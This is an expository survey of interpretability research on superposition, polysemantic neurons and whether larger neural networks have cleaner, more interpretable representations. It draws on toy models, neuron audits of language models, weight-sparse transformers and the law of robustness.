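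Whether a network with too few neurons shares them between features can depend on its training loss. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes networks that had to compute a simple function of each of 100 features with fewer neurons than features. Networks trained on the squared error learned half the features perfectly and ignored the rest, while those trained on the fourth power of the error learned all 100 about equally well. The fourth power penalises a few large errors much more heavily than many small ones, so ignoring a feature adds a lot to the loss. The best solution without shared neurons had about 26 times the fourth-power loss of the trained network.

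Shi and colleagues add that the network's outputs were systematically too small, averaging about 81% of their correct size. They also describe an earlier experiment that seemed to show shared computation under squared error. Later researchers traced the advantage in that experiment to an unintended linear term in the task, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the term. Language models train on a different loss from either experiment, so these results don't establish how much computation language models perform in superposition.

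### From storing examples to storing features

The original toy experiments used unlimited data. In its 2023 follow-up, Anthropic trained the same toy model on limited sets of examples. The networks had 10,000 features and two dimensions. Each feature was active 0.1% of the time, so a typical example contained about ten active features.

With a small training set, the network stored whole examples as if each one were a feature. The hidden vectors of the training examples, which are the points in the plane where the network stored them, formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, while the directions of the features looked disordered.

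The ReLU makes this possible. Suppose that there are T examples, that no two have an active feature in common (almost true here) and that each has length 1. The network can put the examples at equal angles around a circle of radius r. When it sees one of them, the signal for that example's features is proportional to r², and the signal for its nearest neighbour's is proportional to r² cos(2π/T). A suitable negative bias reduces the neighbour's signal to zero, and the right example comes through at full strength if

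r² (1 − cos(2π/T)) = 1

Two dimensions are therefore enough to store any number of such examples exactly, given unlimited precision. But the required radius grows from 2.3 for 10 examples to 22.5 for 100, and weight decay penalises the large parameters needed to produce it.

With a large training set, the network instead stored five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. At intermediate sizes, it had no clear arrangement, and its test loss rose to a peak before falling again. This is double descent, and it occurred even though the data contained no wrong labels. Some error was unavoidable because the network had to represent 10,000 features in two dimensions. Anthropic also varied the network's width and found ranges where a wider network did worse.

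This network has 30,000 parameters and can reproduce ten examples exactly in many ways, since the examples can go in any order around the polygon. It is therefore over-parameterised for those data but much too small for the task, because even with unlimited data it can represent only about five of the 10,000 features. Adding data makes this existing shortage visible, because the network can no longer lower its training loss by storing the examples one by one.

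Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, reproduced the main pattern and tested what makes a network switch from storing examples to storing features. Networks began to store features once the training set contained each one about ten times, which takes about 10,000 examples at a frequency of 0.1%. This rule was less exact in networks with more dimensions. Jermyn also tested whether networks switch because they run out of room for more examples. If they did, stronger weight decay should make the switch come earlier, because it limits the radius of the polygon, but it made no difference. These results suggest that a network may need enough evidence to tell features apart before it can store them, and that running out of room may not trigger the switch.

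Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network stored that example in place of the fifth feature, alongside the other four.

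## Do neurons with several meanings show that a network is too small?

Some neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Interpretability researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and people sometimes treat them as evidence that a network has too few parameters. The argument is that the network is too small for its task, so it stores more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, and some neurons end up with several meanings. Trenton Bricken's claim that models are always under-parameterised depends on this link between superposition and size.

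Neither link is reliable. A network can have polysemantic neurons without any superposition, and it can use superposition while losing almost nothing by it.

### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features to represent, f₁ and f₂. It could give each feature its own neuron, or it could rotate them both by 45 degrees:

h₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

h₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

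| Active features | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ only | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| f₂ only | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| both | 1.41 | 0 |

Both neurons now respond to both features, so anyone who studied either neuron alone would call it polysemantic. But the features' directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. Later layers can recover them exactly as f₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and f₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2.

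Real neurons also apply a function such as the ReLU, which gives some advantage to lining features up with neurons. The ReLU turns negative values of h₂ into zero, so the layer gives the same output for f₂ = 1 on its own as for both features at one half. This advantage isn't always strong, because if the features stay between 0 and 1, a bias of 1/√2 keeps the second neuron from going negative and the ReLU loses no information.

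The residual stream has no such function. If we rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would make the same predictions (leaving aside some details of normalisation). The stream's individual coordinates therefore need not mean anything.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* describes a real case that resembles the rotation. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the principal components of the activations were easier to interpret than the neurons and captured more of what the network represents. Principal components are perpendicular directions, and a layer can't have more of them than it has neurons. So at least some of the difficulty in interpreting AlexNet's neurons seems to come from analysing the activations along the wrong axes.

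A neuron can also respond to two things because the calculation combines them. One way for a network to multiply x by y is to use

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4

and approximate each square with a few neurons. A neuron that helps to compute (x + y)² fires when either x or y is large, even though two quantities in two dimensions need no compression.

Neurons can also acquire several meanings by chance. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) studied small networks with at least as many neurons as features. Each feature starts with weak, random connections to all the neurons. Training strengthens each connection in proportion to its current size, while a penalty on large values shrinks them all by the same amount. Each feature's strongest initial connection therefore tends to survive, while its others disappear.

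With m neurons, two features end up on the same one with a probability of about 1/m. Among n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

expected number of pairs that share a neuron ≈ n²/2m

In about half of these pairs, the two connections have opposite signs. If the two features are never active together, a ReLU at the output can then separate them, so training leaves both on the same neuron. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, about 25 such pairs would remain, even though the network has ten neurons for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity.

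Butterworth (2025), in *Superposition Without Compression*, argues more generally that solutions with entangled features vastly outnumber those without. The rotation shows how this could work. Later layers can recover the two features at any angle, but each feature has its own neuron only at multiples of 90 degrees. If training ended at random on one of these equally good solutions, it would almost never end at a multiple of 90 degrees. Butterworth demonstrated the effect in a toy example and only hypothesised that it holds in large networks.

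Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, correctly objected that Butterworth was treating superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing, and Butterworth promised to revise the post. Rotating the features makes the neurons polysemantic but doesn't put the features in superposition, because there are no more features than dimensions. The argument still applies to polysemantic neurons, so it still undermines them as evidence that a network is too small. Its weak point is the assumption that the entangled solutions work equally well, because with a ReLU they may not.

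### Superposition without much of a loss

Superposition is a response to a shortage of dimensions, which isn't the same as a shortage of parameters. For example, adding layers to a transformer adds parameters without widening the residual stream.

The missing dimensions may also raise the loss very little. When two features share one dimension and each is active 0.1% of the time, the average squared error is about 0.000002, which is all that a second dimension would remove. A network can even use superposition when it has more than enough parameters for its data. Anthropic's toy network did this when it stored ten training examples, arranged in a polygon, in two dimensions.

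The argument also fails in reverse, because a network can be too small without having neurons with several meanings. Butterworth wrote that an under-parameterised model has no alternative to polysemantic neurons, but it can leave features out instead. When all features were always active, the toy model of superposition left most of them out and had no superposition, even though it was much too small.

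### The cat-and-car neuron, reinterpreted

The neuron that responds to cats and cars belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It became the standard example of polysemanticity through *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected that interpretation in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

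In the new interpretation, the neuron detects a V shape. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report (高, 2026), pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all activate the neuron, while round things such as balls and wheels push its value the other way.

The earlier mistake came partly from the tools. To see what a neuron detects, researchers generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training set contains many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in these images even when the neuron responded to something else. Cammarata's team forced the generated images to activate the network in the same way as real photographs, and also looked at what suppresses each neuron.

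The other famous example from *Zoom In* was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons. This was more direct evidence of superposition, because the network seemed to be storing the car feature there for later neurons to read out. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads out that combination. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, which can be true of a dog or a car. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind. The toy models show that small networks learn superposition, but the best-known evidence that image classifiers do it now looks doubtful.

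Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. When Cammarata added architectural improvements that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Better tools can't explain all of the improvement, because Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and its deep layers were still hard to interpret.

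The model's size and training data stayed the same, so a lack of parameters can't have made the original neurons hard to read. The layers may still have been short of room, however. Cammarata says faults in the original design made the later layers "overflow", and the improved design may use the same number of parameters more efficiently.

### Smaller networks with coarser neurons

If a lack of capacity caused polysemanticity, shrinking a network should make its neurons harder to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found their neurons broadly interpretable at every size. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the larger networks had several for particular kinds of car.

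In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The network has no residual stream at that point, so information can't bypass the layer. Cammarata reports that all ten neurons were still interpretable, but each covered more features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

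The way neurons write their output helps to explain this. A feed-forward neuron in a transformer adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out. Suppose that two features ideally need the vectors u and v but have to share a neuron. If they are equally common and never occur together, the best single vector is the average of the two, and the squared error for each feature is

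‖u − v‖²/4

If two vectors of length 1 are perpendicular, the error is 0.5. If their dot product is 0.9, as it might be for two similar cars, the error is 0.05. So when a network has to merge features, merging related ones causes the least error.

This calculation leaves out superposition, which works best for rare features. Almost every photograph contains curves, so the ten-neuron layer is a poor place to look for superposition. The 300-fold series is a better test, because each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes appears in only about 0.1% of the photographs, but a language model has to handle things that are far rarer and more varied than these classes.

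Coarse neurons, which respond to broad categories, are a sign of a small network. If one neuron covers all cars, later layers have less information for telling a taxi from a minivan. A network can therefore be under-parameterised for its task even if each of its neurons has one clear meaning.

### How many neurons have one job?

A neuron in a current language model can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata calls each side a pole. Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

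Results in 2023 were much worse. In one study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the new figure, because it depends on how many weak activations the researchers include and what they count as a single meaning. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. The tools also wrongly identified some second meanings. A neuron for the Titanic was often predicting that the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. For strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of poles that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, but from small samples.

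Counting poles separately also misses one kind of superposition. In the toy models, the simplest arrangement puts two unrelated features at opposite ends of one dimension. Cammarata would count such a neuron as having two clean poles. The 90% figure is therefore consistent with up to twice as many unrelated features as neurons, though it suggests that few poles represent many features.

Most of the remaining odd combinations of meanings come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing, then comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so the two look unrelated unless one knows that "diy" links them.

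Someone with enough imagination can connect almost any two things through a chain of associations, which weakens this explanation. Watching a neuron during training makes the explanation more convincing, because the offshoots should appear in the right order. A stricter test would be to ask people or models to explain both real pairs of activating texts from the same neuron and random pairs from different neurons. If they found equally good chains for both, recursive generalization would explain nothing.

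Some researchers are unconvinced by the essay as a whole. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. This estimate is consistent with the count of poles, since people can label most of a machine's parts without knowing how they work together.

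### Tests on language models

In the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts. They began by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero for every token in the experts that the router had chosen. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

The experiment did not alter the one expert that is always on. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a critical reply that also tests 22 other models, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, once that expert is included. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% gives the same rise in loss. The 2.9% rise is not trivial. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, it is about 0.06 nats, slightly more than the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts from halving the size of Llama-3-8B.

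Different tokens use different neurons, so a model could need every neuron it has while using few of them at a time. Sparse activity therefore doesn't show that a model has spare neurons. It also doesn't show that the model avoids superposition, because rarely active features are the easiest for networks to store that way.

In parts of the study more directly relevant to polysemanticity, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They then grouped cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping by connections reduces the need to judge whether two texts are about the same thing.

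They also used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons, and tested whether a judge model could predict the neurons' behaviour from them. The judge could tell text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description that gets only the topic right will pass. In a harder test, the judge estimated a neuron's activation at every token. Replacing the neuron's activations with these estimates undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron, though this figure covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

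A neuron's inputs can also be more varied than its effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", though someone who saw only the input texts would call it polysemantic. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

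They also found that a model's knowledge of a fact usually depends on many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to it. Such combinations let a model store many more facts than it has neurons. There are about 166 million ways to choose three neurons out of 1,000, and each neuron can keep one meaning in every combination it belongs to. This is superposition if we count every fact as a feature, because there are then far more features than neurons and their directions overlap. It may not be if we count only the reusable parts, such as "John", because there may be no more of these than neurons.

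Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether neurons are a good unit for explaining a particular behaviour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the beginnings of sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". They then looked for a small set of neurons, or circuit, that was enough to produce the right verb. To test a circuit, they replaced the activation of every other neuron with its average and calculated

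faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (full model's score − baseline)

Here the score is how strongly the model favours the right verb form, and the baseline is the score when every neuron has its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 brought the faithfulness close to 1.

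Earlier researchers had often used sparse autoencoders for this work. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons could be just as small as those built from autoencoder features. To get this result, they needed a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, and they had to measure the neurons themselves rather than the feed-forward layer's output. The individual coordinates of that output, like those of the residual stream, need not mean anything, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger.

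A small circuit doesn't show that its neurons have only one meaning, because the same neurons could also be part of unrelated circuits. Subject-verb agreement is also a very common pattern, so even a model with too few neurons would probably develop dedicated neurons for it before almost any other pattern.

### Compression in the residual stream

A shortage of capacity may not show up in a network's neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained, under-parameterised transformer compresses features in its residual stream but not in its feed-forward neurons. Linsefors restricts the claim to models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity has no need to compress anything.

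One of her four reasons is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Feed-forward neurons can remove weak interference, as the ReLU does in the toy models, but if they also carried overlapping features, they would add interference of their own.

Linsefors also points out that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 dimensions, and each of the 32 feed-forward layers that write to it has 14,336 neurons, which makes 112 neurons per dimension. The neurons' output vectors therefore have to overlap, even if every neuron has exactly one meaning.

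A network could correct its own errors, as one of the toy networks did when it used a neuron to cancel a false signal. Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile. The neurons that make the corrections could have been doing something else, so sharing neurons would have to free up more of them than the corrections use.

Linsefors's remaining reason is a measurement from a project she worked on. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, splits a language model's parameters into subcomponents that each carry out a small part of its computation, with only a few needed for any one input. She notes that the project found fewer active subcomponents than neurons in the feed-forward layers. If those layers computed many more things than they had neurons, we would expect more subcomponents than neurons. But the method looks for simple decompositions, so it could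 miss rare functions or merge several into one.

Linsefors's position fits the evidence from neurons better than the idea that superposition is everywhere. It also means that an under-parameterised model can have legible neurons, contrary to what people assume when they treat polysemantic neurons as the sign of too few parameters.

### The shortage that legible neurons rule out

If the counts hold up, today's language models have enough neurons that they don't have to use each one for many unrelated features. This matters because the toy models made such sharing look likely. But the counts cover only neurons, and a model can be too small in other ways.

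A network can be too small even if each of its neurons has only one meaning. Its residual stream can be too narrow, so that the neurons interfere with each other when they write to it. Its neurons can be too coarse, like those in the smallest versions of InceptionV1. It can also lack neurons for rare things, and examining the existing neurons would not reveal this.

A model can also run out of storage. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how to build feed-forward layers that store facts without training. To store F facts, these layers need a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is the best possible rate, and they cite evidence that trained language models come close to it. This limit depends on how much information the connections hold, whether or not the neurons have clear meanings.

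Each feed-forward neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 parameters, which determine what activates it and what it adds to the layer's output. At 2 bits per parameter, they could store about 25,000 bits. A twenty-word description of the neuron contains a few hundred bits at most, so it can be accurate without showing how much of the remaining capacity is used.

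## Do larger models have cleaner representations?

People call a model's representations "cleaner" when its features overlap less, each neuron has fewer meanings, fewer parts are active for each prediction, or its outputs change more smoothly with the input. Some researchers expect larger models to be easier to understand because they have more room to keep features separate. But increasing a model's size can improve one of these properties while making another worse.

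### Olah's conjecture

In 2019, Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, suggested that models become harder to understand as they grow more capable, then easier, then harder again. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah commented on the post that the summary was fairly accurate.

Very simple models are easy to interpret. In linear regression, for example, each input has one coefficient. More complex models are messier, which Olah attributes to their lacking the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on "confused concepts" that only roughly match. Still more powerful models have room for the proper concepts, which people often share. Olah expected this improvement to continue until about human-level performance. After that, models would use concepts that are just as crisp but unfamiliar, and increasingly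 hard for people to learn.

Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. But InceptionV1 has about a tenth as many parameters, so the example links interpretability to capability, not size. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan also doubted the evidence in a later review of the post. Image classifiers seemed to use human-like concepts, but Filan thought it was hard to be confident that they did without knowing how the networks constructed them. Filan added that even clear concepts can be hard to find, as neuroscientists know from studying human brains.

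Cammarata's InceptionV1 networks showed no messy stage at intermediate sizes, across a 300-fold range. The smaller networks' coarse neurons may be a mild form of the confused concepts Olah had in mind, but a neuron that responds to cars in general doesn't represent a confused concept.

### Overlap between features

Extra dimensions reduce interference if the features stay the same, since doubling a layer's width roughly halves the squared error from overlap. However, a larger model also learns more features. Storing them adds little interference by itself, but more features may also be active on each token. If twice as many are active at once, the benefit of doubling the width disappears.

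Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested the effect of crowding by giving small networks more neurons but no more nonzero weights. They trained a network, split each neuron into two or four, and divided the original neuron's inputs among the new ones. They then deleted the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same, and trained the original and the wider network for the same length of time.

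In one task, a network with eight neurons had to detect whether any of eight groups of four inputs had all its inputs on. The original network was 78.7% accurate. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when the researchers kept each group's inputs together, and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

A random split helps because it separates groups that would otherwise share a neuron. Suppose that each neuron becomes α new ones, each reading a random 1/α of the inputs. The eight inputs of two groups all reach a given new neuron with a probability of about α⁻⁸. There are α times as many neurons, so

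expected collisions fall by a factor of α⁸/α = α⁷

which is 128 for α = 2. Fewer neurons also read any one group in full, but by the same reasoning their number falls only by α³, or 8.

Splitting neurons also improved image classifiers, but the benefit shrank as the original networks got wider. When Kong and colleagues increased the number of image classes along with the width, much more of the benefit remained. This supports the counter-argument, because the wider networks were still crowded when they had more to represent. Networks with as many neurons and nonzero weights as the split ones generally did worse if the new neurons' inputs overlapped, so the number of neurons wasn't the only cause of the improvement.

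Greater width therefore reduces overlap for a fixed task. But language has a long tail of rare skills and facts, so a larger language model may keep filling the space it gains with more of them. Kong and colleagues didn't test transformers, so their experiments can't show how much this happens.

### Meanings per neuron

Early measurements on language models suggested that larger models had neurons that were harder to interpret. This is the opposite of what one might expect, because more neurons allow finer categories, which should make each neuron's meaning more specific.

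Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They gave GPT-4 text that strongly activated a neuron, and it wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Another copy of GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The explanation's score was usually the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

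Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI's summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, with a score of at least 0.8. Scores were lower in later layers, and Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024) says they "plummet" as the model under study gets larger. OpenAI suggests that larger models may score worse because later layers are harder to explain.

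These results seem to contradict Olah's conjecture, but they may show a limit of the method. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and a short description may be too crude for a neuron that detects something specific. The scores can also make an explanation look better than it is. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 XL's neurons respond to everything their explanations cover and nothing else, and found high error rates even for the highest-confidence explanations.

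Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for directions that were easier to explain than its neurons. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. The result shows that a layer whose neurons score badly can still contain clear features. It doesn't show that the whole layer is easy to explain, because the search favoured directions with simple explanations.

Newer methods give much better results for neurons, and Cammarata reports similar results for models of very different sizes. Testing whether neurons become clearer as models get larger would require applying one of these methods in the same way to a whole family of language models. The fall in GPT-4's scores is weak evidence that neurons become less clear.

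### Active parts per prediction

A model might be easier to understand if each prediction depended on fewer neurons. Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons for each prediction but a larger number of them, so they look cleaner only when we measure the share.

inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense and six of them mixtures of experts. The study repeated the test of Tigges and colleagues, who had set one model's weakest activations to zero, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. It also fell with size in the other three dense families, but the number of neurons rose in all four:

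| Family | Parameters | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

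The same percentage rise in loss is more serious for a larger model. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a 2.9% rise would make a 27-billion-parameter model only about as good as one with 8 billion parameters, and a 270-million-parameter model about as good as one with 190 million. Under this test, the largest model can therefore lose much more of the benefit of its size, which could explain part of the fall in the share. A stricter limit for larger models would make the number of neurons they need rise even faster.

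These counts are also weak evidence that the number of active features grows faster than the width of the residual stream. The residual stream has 640 dimensions in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 5,376 in the largest, so the number of necessary neurons per dimension rises from about 22 to 53. If each neuron wrote a separate feature, the larger model's residual stream would be more crowded despite its greater width. But neurons often write related features, and later layers can erase what earlier ones wrote, so the number of necessary neurons is only a rough guide to the number of active features.

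Mixture-of-experts models can appear to have cleaner representations than they do, because each neuron is examined only on the narrow set of tokens the router sends it. In two such models, the expert neurons seemed unusually selective, since their strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens. But inneratom-ai found that they looked almost as selective when the tokens were grouped by a standard clustering method instead of by the router, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the narrow grouping.

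Larger models become simpler in one respect if training forces them to use few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They measured legibility on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with the same loss on general code.

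In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the text. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The sparse model judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so the researchers expected long lists to dilute the signal and cause errors. The prediction held in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

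When Gao and colleagues widened their models but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the loss fell and the circuits became smaller. The wider models had fewer connections per neuron and more possible positions for those connections. Specifying the positions of L nonzero weights among N possible ones takes on the order of L log N bits, so a wider model can also hold more information with the same number of nonzero weights.

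Ordinary language models, by contrast, gain nonzero weights as they get wider, and their training doesn't reward having few connections. The experiment shows that size makes simpler circuits possible, but the models needed a strong constraint to learn them. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Some units in the circuits for harder tasks still had several meanings.

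A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in such models have an understandable role, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

### Smoothness

The strongest mathematical argument for larger models concerns smooth functions. A function's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. An image classifier with a high L may change its answer after a tiny change to the input image.

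Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than fitting it at all. For n examples with d dimensions each and a network with p parameters, their law of robustness is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

where σ² is the noise in the labels and ε is how far the training error falls below σ². About n parameters can be enough for a fit, but L must then be at least on the order of √d. Keeping L constant as d grows takes about nd parameters.

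Suppose that the labels are random, each either −1 or 1. The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of a high-dimensional input stays close to its average almost everywhere. Such a function will rarely be near −1 on many inputs and near 1 on many others. The probability that one particular function fits all n labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about

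e^(p − nd/L²)

This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging that condition gives the law.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels but varies in far fewer independent ways. If that smaller number, the effective dimension, is 15 to 150, the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy on deliberately altered images jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured a different kind of robustness.

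"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a good robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. The estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension of the images, which the paper takes to be about a hundredth of the 200,000 numbers in each image. The paper also cites a published estimate of about 40, which would require only about 560 million parameters, a size that existing networks had already reached. The calculation also assumes 14 million images, while the usual training set has 1.28 million.

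The law also depends on the distribution of the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker bound, proportional to √(n/p), for any data in a bounded space. It also shows that with enough examples relative to the dimension, no exact fit can stay smooth, however many parameters it has. *Does Order Matter* (2026) mentions a more recent extension to common classification losses.

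For today's language models, the law gives little reason to expect a benefit from size. It applies only when a model fits its training data so closely that it must have memorised some of the noise, and a model like Llama-3-8B can't do that across its training text. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level may avoid the problem even in a smaller network. The law also sets only a lower limit on L, so it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will make a large network smooth.

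### Do larger models resemble each other?

If small models each distort concepts differently and larger models learn the undistorted concepts, larger models should become more alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that this is happening. It predicts that larger models will come closer to the best representation for a task, and that a preference for simple solutions will stop them from using their extra parameters to develop very different ones.

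Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 images with captions. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten most similar images according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model, then measured the fraction of pairs that appeared in both lists. The overlap was greater for better language models, but it reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They left open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

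Even perfect agreement between two models' lists of neighbours wouldn't mean that their neurons are clean. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change the distances between inputs, so the lists could be identical even if only one model had a separate neuron for each feature.

Later studies disagree about how much of the trend is real. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated representations. Wider models score higher by chance on measures that compare the overall arrangement of inputs, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. When they corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of inputs, the trend in overall arrangement largely disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained.

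But the correction may have removed a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score among many layers can itself reverse a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend with language-model size did not reverse. They conclude that it is still an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

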